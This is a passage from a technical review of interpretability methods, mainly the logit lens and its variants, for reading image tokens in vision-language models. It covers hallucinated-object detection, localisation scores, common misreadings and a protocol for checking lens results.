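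Guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of real objects. About 93% of the objects mentioned in LLaVA-NeXT's captions were real, so an mAP of 0.95 is hardly better than guessing, and the AUC is the better measure here.

Internal confidence seems far better than output probability in the two older models, but that baseline was probably too weak. When Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, the advantage shrank from 21–28 points to 6–7. Output probability got an AUC of 0.81 and internal confidence 0.88 on InstructBLIP, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

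One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues took the highest output probability among a word's tokens, while Chen and colleagues used only the first token. Once a model has written the first part of a word, the rest is often nearly certain, whether or not the object is in the picture.

Internal confidence is also not a calibrated probability that the object is in the image. Jiang and colleagues flagged hallucinations using a threshold of 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT, so a score of 0.3 would count as a real object in LLaVA-1.5 but a hallucination in LLaVA-NeXT.

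Feucht and colleagues scored each layer separately, which shows how early a lens can detect an object. For each category, they usually used 512 COCO photographs with the object and 512 random ones without it. The verbalization lens had a nearly perfect AUC in every layer, including layer 0. The plain logit lens gave the two groups clearly different average probabilities only in late layers, although its AUC showed some signal earlier. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can reflect differences even when the probabilities are tiny.

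The photographs without the object were chosen at random, so the kind of scene may have raised the lens's score. A lens that only detected kitchens would do fairly well on "oven". Telling real objects from hallucinated ones in captions is harder, because models often hallucinate objects that suit the scene.

### Scores for where the object is

Jiang and colleagues also used LLaVA-1.5 to outline objects in ImageNet photographs. The model named the object, and they scored each patch by the highest lens probability of that name across layers. They then enlarged the 24 by 24 map of scores to the size of the image and marked everything above a threshold as the object.

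A common measure of such outlines is intersection over union:

IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

Intersection over union (IoU) is |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|, where P is the area the method marks and T is the area people labelled. Suppose a dog covers 16 of 100 patches and the lens marks 10, 8 of them on the dog. The IoU is 8 / (10 + 16 − 8) = 0.44. Marking all 100 patches would give 0.16. The mIoU is the mean IoU over many cases.

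| Method | Part of the model used | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image | Language model | 67.3% | 39.3% | 74.0% |
| Attention | CLIP | 69.8% | 45.2% | 77.3% |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 75.6% | 53.6% | 80.2% |
| Logit lens | Language model | 76.2% | 54.3% | 79.9% |

The logit lens outlines objects much better than the language model's attention does, but only about as well as TextSpan, which uses the attention heads of the same CLIP encoder and no language model. The encoder therefore already had nearly all the information about where objects are that the lens later recovers.

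Results vary widely between words. In another test by Jiang and colleagues, on about 56,000 labelled COCO patches, the lens's top three predictions included the correct class for 32.7% of patches. The rate was 92% for "toilet" and 0.5% for "person". Without "person", which accounts for a fifth of the patches, the overall rate would be about 41%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that patches showing people decode to more specific words, such as "skier" or "girl". In a photograph that LLaVA described as showing men in uniform, "man" had an internal confidence of 96%. Part of the measured error therefore comes from a mismatch between the lens's words and COCO's labels.

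Feucht and colleagues compared the plain logit lens with the verbalization lens on 512 COCO photographs, which usually contain several objects. They scored individual image tokens, counting a token as part of an object if the object covered more than 10% of the token's patch. As a control, they built a third lens from randomly chosen attention heads.

| Model and measure | Logit lens | Verbalization lens | Random heads |
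|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mIoU | 0.161 | 0.190 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mAP | 0.374 | 0.407 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mIoU | 0.223 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mAP | 0.462 | 0.463 | 0.224 |

The verbalization lens scores slightly better than the logit lens, except for mAP on the smaller model, where the two are equal. All the mIoU values are low. On average, 15.7% of the tokens belonged to the object, so marking the whole image as the object would give an mIoU of about 0.157. The logit lens barely exceeds this on the larger model.

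The mAP values are more encouraging, because a random ranking of the tokens would score only about 0.157. Tokens on the object tend to rank above the others, even though the outlines are poor. Much of the difference between the two metrics may come from the threshold, because mIoU uses one threshold for every word and photograph, while average precision depends only on the ranking of tokens for one object in one photograph. If "toilet" peaks at a probability of 0.9 and "person" at 0.004, no single threshold suits both. The best threshold for the logit lens on Qwen3-VL-8B was a probability of only 0.0003.

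Feucht and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that some image tokens store general information about the picture instead of information about their own patch. Object words would then have high probabilities at patches that don't contain the object.

These scores also cover only class names that the tokenizer encodes as a single token, which is 56 of COCO's 80 for the Qwen3-VL models. This excludes names such as "hot dog" and "traffic light", so the results may not hold for objects with longer or rarer names.

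### Questions that go beyond naming an object

Suppose someone asks what colour a woman's hair is, and the model answers "green" because her jacket is green. The logit lens finds "green" at the jacket patches, so internal confidence is high and the wrong answer passes. Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, use this example to motivate ContextualLens, which replaces the word's fixed row in the unembedding matrix with the hidden states of the model's own answer:

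score = max over patches j of cos(ā, h(j, l))

Here ā is the average hidden state of the answer's tokens at one layer, and h(j, l) is the state of patch j at another layer. The answer comes after the question, so the state for "green" can also represent that the answer concerns hair. That state should then match a patch that shows a green jacket less well.

Phukan and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of short questions, using 250 questions in each category. The table gives the mAP for telling correct answers from hallucinated ones with Qwen2-VL-7B.

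| Question type | Random | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Printed text | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Counting | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

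The logit lens scores close to random on attributes, comparisons and relations. Most of the attribute questions are about colour. A lens can often detect that a colour is somewhere in the image, but this doesn't show which object has it.

ContextualLens beats the logit lens in every category here. In the other model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B, its gains on attributes, comparisons and relations are 0.04 to 0.09, and output probability does better than ContextualLens on counting, environment and printed text. Counting is hard for any method that matches an answer to patches, because a patch showing one person doesn't resemble a number. In one photograph of people, the answers "3" and "2" scored nearly the same, at 0.891 and 0.892.

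Phukan and colleagues gave ContextualLens an advantage by choosing its two layers on a separate set of 250 questions from each category, while the logit lens used the maximum over all layers. For InternLM, they also chose the layers without any questions from the category being tested. Most scores hardly changed, so tuning to the category doesn't explain the gains for that model.

The method also improved localisation on two datasets in which people had marked the part of the image that supports an answer. Phukan and colleagues then averaged the patch states inside every possible rectangle and picked the rectangle most similar to the answer. This was often much more precise than marking individual patches, but it could miss large parts of the evidence, because a small piece of a red coat, for example, is enough to match the answer "red".

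Both lenses use the same image tokens, so the logit lens's poor results on attributes don't show that the tokens lack the relevant information. However, ContextualLens also uses the answer's states, which depend on the image and the question and may reflect the model's confidence, so its gains can't all be attributed to information in the image tokens.

### How internal confidence compares with other detectors

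Chen and colleagues compared seven ways of detecting hallucinated objects in captions, using six models and 5,000 COCO photographs. The labels came from matching caption words against COCO's annotations. Matching can mislabel a word, for example when "orange" refers to a colour, so they removed the words it consistently mislabelled. They also included a baseline that ignores the image and uses only the position of the object's word in the caption.

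| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.70 |
| Entropy of the output distribution | 0.72 |
| ContextualLens | 0.73 |
| Internal confidence | 0.76 |
| GLSim (similarity to image tokens and to the prompt's last token) | 0.80 |
| Word position | 0.80 |
| Attention to earlier caption words | 0.81 |
| Attention to the image | 0.81 |

Hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, so distrusting later words detects them better on average than internal confidence does. ContextualLens does worse than internal confidence on average, although it does better on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Its advantage on questions about attributes and comparisons doesn't reliably extend to naming objects.

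The averages make internal confidence look worse than it is, because the attention scores depend heavily on word position. Chen and colleagues kept the captions from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 but replaced the photographs with a blank grey image. The two attention detectors performed almost as well as before, while internal confidence fell to chance or below. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations came earlier, and the attention detectors fell to near chance and scored below internal confidence.

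Internal confidence can't depend on a word's position in the caption, because the causal mask stops the caption from affecting the image tokens. It also contains information the other detectors lack. Adding it to a classifier that already combined word position, both attention scores, GLSim and ContextualLens raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.61 to 0.66.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also argues for decoding the image tokens instead of measuring attention. It reports that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong attention in the middle and late layers, but that the attended regions decode to the object's word only when the object is real.

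### Presence, location and the two accounts

An object counts as detected if its word has a high probability at any image token, even one outside the object. Suppose a dog covers 96 patches, and "dog" has a probability of 0.9 at one of them and almost zero elsewhere. The presence score is 0.9, but with a threshold of 0.5 the IoU is 1/96, or about 0.01. If that token were in the sky instead, the presence score would be the same and the IoU would be zero.

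Internal confidence detects hallucinations better in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA-1.5, even though InstructBLIP's image tokens don't correspond to patches. Detection with this measure therefore doesn't depend on tokens being tied to particular locations in the image.

Location could still improve detection. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Global Scores* that whole-image scores are limited because a hallucinated word may correlate weakly with many scattered regions. A maximum doesn't distinguish this pattern from a compact group of matching patches.

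Good detection doesn't show whether the language model aligned existing information or added its own. Under both accounts, an image token on a dog should decode to "dog" in some layer. The accounts differ on the depth at which the word appears, and taking the maximum over layers discards that depth. In the quarter-turn toy example, the accuracy of a detector based on the logit lens would rise from chance to perfect even though the patches gained no information. The segmentation results from CLIP alone and the verbalization lens's success at layer 0 fit the alignment account better, but they concern visible objects, which can be recognized with little background knowledge.

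Hallucinated objects provide a more useful test. If the language model added "chair" to the image tokens of a picnic table, internal confidence would be high for the missing chair, and the detector would fail. Chen and colleagues isolated the hallucinations that the model would repeat if it were given a blank image and the same caption up to that point. These probably come from associations between words. In the larger LLaVA-1.5, internal confidence detected them clearly better than either output score. This suggests that the model makes many such associations at the text positions without adding them strongly to the image tokens.

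The internal detectors did not consistently outperform the output scores on the remaining hallucinations, which depend on the image. If the encoder represents a bush as a bear, a lens may correctly read "bear" from the image tokens, and the detector will classify the bear as a real object.

A more direct test would use photographs of tables without chairs and compare the readings for "chair" and "giraffe" at each layer. The verbalization lens would suit this test better than the logit lens because it can read object words at layer 0. If "chair" scored higher at layer 0, the association would come from the encoder or the lens's weights. If the gap grew with depth, the language model would probably be strengthening the association, since the lens's weights are the same at every layer.

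## How lens readings mislead and how to check them

The logit lens returns a word for any vector, even a random one, because some vocabulary entry always scores highest. A word that fits the picture may come from the language model's guess at the next word or from another part of the picture, or it may count as a match only because the scoring rule is lenient. When the word doesn't fit, the vector may still contain content that another method would find.

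### A likely next word in place of the content

The clearest case is the patch with the printed word "couch", where LatentLens returned "couch" and the plain logit lens returned "so potato", a continuation of the phrase "couch potato". At other patches, Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens returned "Tomato", apparently the actual next word in the printed text.

"Tomato" is a more troublesome reading than "potato", which looks wrong, because "tomato" would pass many tests. There is a tomato elsewhere in the image, so a judge that accepts words for anything in the image would count the reading as correct.

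This error is harder to recognise in photographs of objects. If a patch of a dog decodes to "leash", the word could be an association, the expected end of "dog leash", or a real leash that someone overlooked. One check is to use images of printed words that strongly suggest the next word, such as "peanut" or "New", with nothing printed after them. If the lens returns "butter" and "York" at some layer, that layer tends to predict the next word, and lens readings of photographs at that layer are less trustworthy. The rank of "peanut" at the patch would show whether the lens can still recover the printed word as well as the prediction.

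### Word fragments and other languages

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, and the logit lens can return only single pieces. Neo and colleagues completed "diam" as "diamond" because the patch came from a patterned sweater. But "diam" also begins "diameter", and "swe" begins "sweet" as well as "sweater". Because the picture guided these guesses, the completed words are not independent evidence about it. A fairer test would be to have someone who hasn't seen the picture complete the fragments.

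Some fragments are also misleading because they are words themselves. Krojer and colleagues give the example of "belfry", which a tokenizer splits into "b", "elf" and "ry". If the logit lens returned "elf" at a church tower, the reading would seem wrong even though it was part of the right word. LatentLens can rejoin the pieces because it stores the whole phrase. Scoring that accepts any piece of a multi-word name makes the opposite mistake, such as counting "dog" as a match for "hot dog" when the image shows a dog.

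Splitting a string into several tokens may affect the model as well as the lens. Fan and colleagues drew objects and short strings small enough to fit into one patch. Recognition worked for strings such as "Fu", "Ty" and even "Jack", but was much worse for strings that the tokenizer splits, such as "tT" and "gb". A single image token may therefore hold one vocabulary entry more easily than a sequence of them. This is tentative, because the whole test had only 70 images and "tT" is also much rarer than "Jack".

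Readings in other languages cause a similar problem. The verbalization lens, which decodes image tokens through the attention heads a model uses to read printed text, often gives Chinese words for Qwen3-VL. Feucht and colleagues think this is because the models are Chinese, but Krojer and colleagues list unrelated Chinese entries among the failures of the logit lens. Scoring against an English word list would therefore miss correct readings, and treating every Chinese word as a probable translation would accept unrelated words. Translating each entry before scoring it avoids both errors.

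### Function words in the last layers

In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to image patches at layers 26–28 and mostly got punctuation and words such as "a", "in" and "by". After they removed a component that the image tokens share with text, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

One of the original readings is a special marker from Qwen's vocabulary, so the model was probably Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. The readings would then come from its last three layers, where an image token's state has little or no further effect on the answer. The function words may just be common continuations from text.

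To find the shared component, Saini and colleagues took vectors for the tokens of training captions and computed their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The top few were nearly the same for captions from different datasets. With m as the average text vector and k₁, k₂ and so on as the top components, the edit to an image token v is:

v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ

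After the removal, every image token has the same value along each removed direction as the average text vector. The fine-tuning experiments removed two directions.

They argue that these directions carry a linguistic bias that hides visual detail. If so, removing them reveals words that were already there, but the removal could also create the readings. The first explanation has some support, because after the edit every patch has the same value along those directions. If one patch then reads "bench" and another "refrigerator", the difference must come from the rest of the state.

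The ranking can still depend on the edit, though. Suppose the unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 1, 0) for "grass" and (0, 0, 1) for the comma, and a dog patch has the state (2, 1, 5). The lens returns the comma. Setting the third coordinate to zero makes it return "dog", which was already ahead of "grass", so ignoring punctuation in the original ranking would have given the same result. But if the row for "grass" is (0, 1, 0.5), the edit lowers the logit for "grass" from 3.5 to 1 while "dog" stays at 2, so "dog" overtakes "grass" because of the edit.

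The rank of "bench" among content words before the removal would show which case applies, but the published examples give only the top word before and after. They also cover just eleven patches from four photographs. An edit that favoured nouns in general would match some patches by chance, and a few well-chosen patches could make the edit look accurate.

The paper reports no control that removes other directions, though one would help. Removing two random directions out of several thousand would take away almost nothing, so a fair control would remove directions that account for as much of the variation between image tokens as the text components do. Where the edit is made also matters. If it is made just before decoding, the lens reads the model's own state without a few directions. If it is made in an earlier layer, the later layers process altered input, and the lens may read states that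 never occur in normal use.

Saini and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect COCO's 80 object categories from the image tokens, and the probes performed better after the removal at every layer. The removal can't have made a better linear probe possible, because a probe on the original state can give the removed directions zero weight. The improvement must come from how the probes were trained, perhaps because strong irrelevant variation interfered with training when examples were limited. The result still suggests that these directions make the objects harder to detect.

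The removal also reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object, from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 52.8% to 45.6% in LLaVA-1.5, although LLaVA's captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects. The removed component therefore affects the answers, but this doesn't show that the words from layers 26–28 affect them. It is plausible that the edit reveals existing content, but there is little evidence for this.

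### Words from elsewhere in the picture

In the photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues replaced the image tokens at the background patches where number words appeared. The number words persisted, so they don't depend on what those tokens contained when they entered the language model.

Replacing the apples' own tokens would help show whether attention had copied a count from them. One could also use photographs of two, five and nine apples and see whether the number words change to match.

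Scoring rules can hide errors of this kind. Krojer and colleagues let their judge accept words for things outside the marked region, and these made up about 16% of the accepted words. They describe the picture reasonably well but are poor evidence about the patch. The same applies to "outdoors", which Feucht and colleagues read from a token in Qwen3-VL-8B that may hold general information about the scene.

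The colour a model assigns to an object can also come from the background. When Fan and colleagues drew letters on a background of a different colour, wrong answers about the letters' colour tended to be the background colour. Colour readings therefore need to be tested on objects that differ in colour from their background, because "green" is correct for both a green leaf and the grass around it.

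### Sink tokens and dead tokens

Some image tokens give repeatable readings that mean nothing. Fan and colleagues classed about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens as sink or dead tokens, which are nearly the same in every picture. Sink tokens have a special role in the network, such as attracting a large share of the attention. Dead tokens, about 30% of the total, attract very little.

Some sink tokens come from CLIP, where they have unusually long vectors. When Fan and colleagues averaged the CLIP sinks within each of 1,000 photographs, the averages had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. The others develop inside the language model, where the second layer makes them very similar to the token that marks the start of the text. In the input embedding matrix, the nearest entry is "igh" for the CLIP sinks and "jav" for the language-model sinks. Dead tokens usually match punctuation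 or parts of syllables.

To test whether the model needs these tokens, the researchers removed them from the input and measured average scores on standard tests.

| Image tokens removed | Locating objects | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 52.7 |
| Both kinds of sink | 54.1 | 52.8 |
| Dead tokens | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| As many other tokens, chosen at random | 48.5 | 50.1 |

The last row is a good control because it shows that the tests can detect the loss of useful tokens. Earlier work suggested that CLIP's sinks summarise the whole picture, but Fan and colleagues conclude that they are mostly redundant. The removal test is better evidence for this than the similarity, because at a similarity of 0.99, up to 14% of a vector's length can still point in a different direction, and averaging hides differences between the sinks in one picture. The "outdoors" reading suggests that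 such tokens may do more in some newer models, though it is only one example.

A simple check is to compare a token's reading across unrelated photographs. If the reading is "igh" in all of them, it gives no information about what any one of them shows. It also helps to report scores with and without sink and dead tokens. If 40% of image tokens are sink or dead, and a lens finds fitting words at 45% of all image tokens, all of them outside that group, it has succeeded on 75% of the tokens that could have had a meaningful reading.

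### Object words that spread over the picture

The logit lens can give "cat" a high probability at patches far from the cat. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* shows that maps of where the lens finds an object can be scattered in this way for Qwen2.5-VL, and reports that the lens often works worse on that model than on LLaVA. The paper's scores don't clearly support the comparison, since the original Qwen2.5-VL scores 63.2% when the maps are used to outline objects, and the original LLaVA-1.5 scores 59.4%.

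The paper attributes the spread to image tokens mixing with text tokens inside the language model. This can't be the main cause in the setup it describes, where the image comes before the text, so the causal mask stops the text from changing the image tokens. Attention does copy information from image tokens to text tokens, but without erasing it from the image tokens. Mixing between patches, in the encoder or the language model, is a more likely cause, and the lens itself may add to the spread.

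One way to measure the spread is to divide the word's average probability inside the object's box by its average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means the word is no more probable, on average, inside the box than outside it. For an object that covers 96 of 576 patches, the highest possible ratio is 6.

The paper proposes a training loss to reduce the spread. For a word v and a labelled box B, the loss is:

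L = − average over s inside B of log p(v | h(s)) − average over s outside B of log(1 − p(v | h(s)))

Here p(v | h(s)) is the logit-lens probability of v at image token s. The first term is small when the word is probable inside the box, and the second is small when the word is improbable outside it. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 everywhere, the loss is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. If the probability is 0.9 inside and 0.1 outside, the loss is 0.21. Training adds half of this loss, applied only at the last layer, to the usual loss on the answer words.

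| Model | Training | Outlines from lens maps | Yes-or-no questions about objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Original model | 59.4% | 86.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Usual fine-tuning | 61.2% | 90.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | With the extra loss | 67.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original model | 63.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Usual fine-tuning | 65.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | With the extra loss | 71.2% | 93.9% |

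The ratio also roughly tripled with the extra loss but did not rise with the usual fine-tuning. Accuracy on general questions about images stayed about the same.

The maps improved partly because the loss directly trains the quantity they display, using labelled boxes that the usual fine-tuning does not use. The loss is applied to the image tokens' last-layer states, which no later computation uses, so a model could in principle lower it without changing any answer. Answers to yes-or-no questions also improved, which suggests that the training changed earlier states too, since those answers can't depend on the image tokens' last-layer states.

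Box labels introduce errors of their own. A box around a cat includes some of the floor, and the loss trains those patches to decode to "cat" too, so a sharp map from a model trained this way may follow the box more closely than the object. For "a woman in a blue shirt", the loss trains every patch in the box towards "woman", "blue" and "shirt", even the patches showing her face. Probabilities sum to 1, so the three words can't all have a probability above one third at the same patch.

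### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a lens returns a matching word by chance at 2% of states. A researcher examines a patch at 32 layers and counts it as readable if any layer gives a match. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be:

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

A 2% rate at each layer becomes about 48% across 32 layers if the layers are independent. Real layers are correlated because each one adds an update to the state below it, so neighbouring layers often return the same word. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the rate would be 15%, and if they all returned the same word, it would stay at 2%.

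The problem gets worse when a score also takes the maximum over patches. Internal confidence, a hallucination score, is the highest lens probability anywhere in the image. In LLaVA-1.5, that is the maximum over 576 patches × 32 layers = 18,432 states. If each state had an independent 0.01% chance of a false match, 84% of pictures would have at least one. A threshold chosen on labelled examples can compensate for this, but it may not work for a model with more layers or image tokens.

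Fan and colleagues used a lenient rule and a strict one. Under the lenient rule, they counted an object's label as found if it was among the five nearest input embeddings of any image token. For LLaVA-1.5, this allows up to 2,880 different words per picture, or 9% of the vocabulary. Under the strict rule, they measured the share of tokens inside the object's box that matched its label, which was only about 2% at the input. The lenient rule can show that some token carries the label, but it gives little information about how common such tokens are.

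Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph also raises a score. Neo and colleagues chose layers this way when they reported that 23.7% of patches matched in LLaVA-1.5. Suppose layer 20 matches 30% of patches in one photograph and 10% in another, while layer 25 does the reverse. Each layer averages 20%, but choosing the better layer for each photograph gives an average of 30%. Choosing the layer on one set of photographs and scoring it on another avoids this inflation.

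Accepting any of five words has a similar effect. If each word had an independent 10% chance of seeming to fit, 41% of tokens would pass. Even a 2.5% chance per word would produce 12%, the score LatentLens reached with a barely trained projector. A lenient judge, such as the one that scored LatentLens, makes such chance matches more likely.

Published examples are also often selected. The labels on the example pictures from Neo and colleagues come from a range of middle and late layers, so a reader can't assume any single layer gives all of those words. Random sampling is better. Veikherman and colleagues randomly sampled five patches from each object they showed, and Krojer and colleagues published 20 examples they had not picked by hand.

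The reference text can also bias the matches towards some kinds of word. Nouns make up 45–50% of LatentLens's matches and adjectives about 5%, while words for shape or texture make up less than 1%. Krojer and colleagues warn that these proportions may partly reflect Visual Genome, whose descriptions emphasise objects over actions and relations. The scarcity of shape words is therefore weak evidence that image tokens lack information about shape, especially as probes can recover shape from logit-lens rankings.

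Comparisons between layers are safer because the reference text stays the same. Colour words fall from 5–6% of matches in early layers to about 3% in later ones, and a general shortage of colour words in Visual Genome can't explain that fall. For other claims, researchers could repeat the reading with a different reference text. This check matters most for scientific images and for cultures that Visual Genome covers poorly.

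### Unreadable states that aren't empty

A low score may only mean that the lens is unsuitable for that layer. In LLaVA-1.5, InternVL-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, Fan and colleagues found more correct labels with the embedding lens than with the logit lens in the early and middle layers. They applied both lenses to the same states, so the logit lens was at fault for the labels it missed. Training a lens doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since the tuned lens often did worse than the logit lens on image tokens.

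Checking only the top-ranked words also misses fitting words ranked just below them. Comparing a word's rank at image tokens on the object with its rank elsewhere can reveal even weaker signals.

Odd lens readings, such as punctuation or parts of syllables, first suggested that the dead tokens were empty. Removing them gave stronger evidence, because it did not hurt test performance, while removing the same number of other tokens did. But the tests measure only some abilities, so a token could still hold a detail that none of the questions required.

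### A protocol for checking readings

Before looking at the results, researchers should fix the layers, the scoring rule and the treatment of fragments and translations, using images that they leave out of the final test. The following checks then cover most of the errors:

1. **Shuffled images.** Score each picture's readings against the labels of other pictures. If 60% of readings fit their own picture and 35% fit another one, only the difference of 25 points depends on the picture. Pairing similar scenes makes this test harder, because a lens that only recognises kitchens will otherwise do well on "oven".
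2. **An untrained projector.** Repeat the reading with a random or barely trained projector whose output vectors have normal lengths. Any fitting words that remain don't come from the learned connection between images and text.
3. **Random heads.** If the lens uses selected attention heads, build another from the same number of random heads in similar layers. For an edit that removes directions, remove others that account for as much variation.
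4. **A second lens.** Read the same states with a lens that uses different reference vectors. Disagreements such as "couch" and "potato" can expose a prediction, though two lenses may share an error if they use similar text.
5. **A probe at layer 0.** Before claiming that the language model added a property, test whether a probe can recover it from the image tokens at the input. Train a control probe on shuffled labels to see how much it can learn by memorising.
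6. **An intervention.** Remove the word's direction from the image tokens at layers where later positions still read them, and compare the effect with that of an equally large random edit. If the answer changes only after the first edit, the model probably uses that direction. If neither edit changes it, the same information may still reach the answer through other directions or other tokens.
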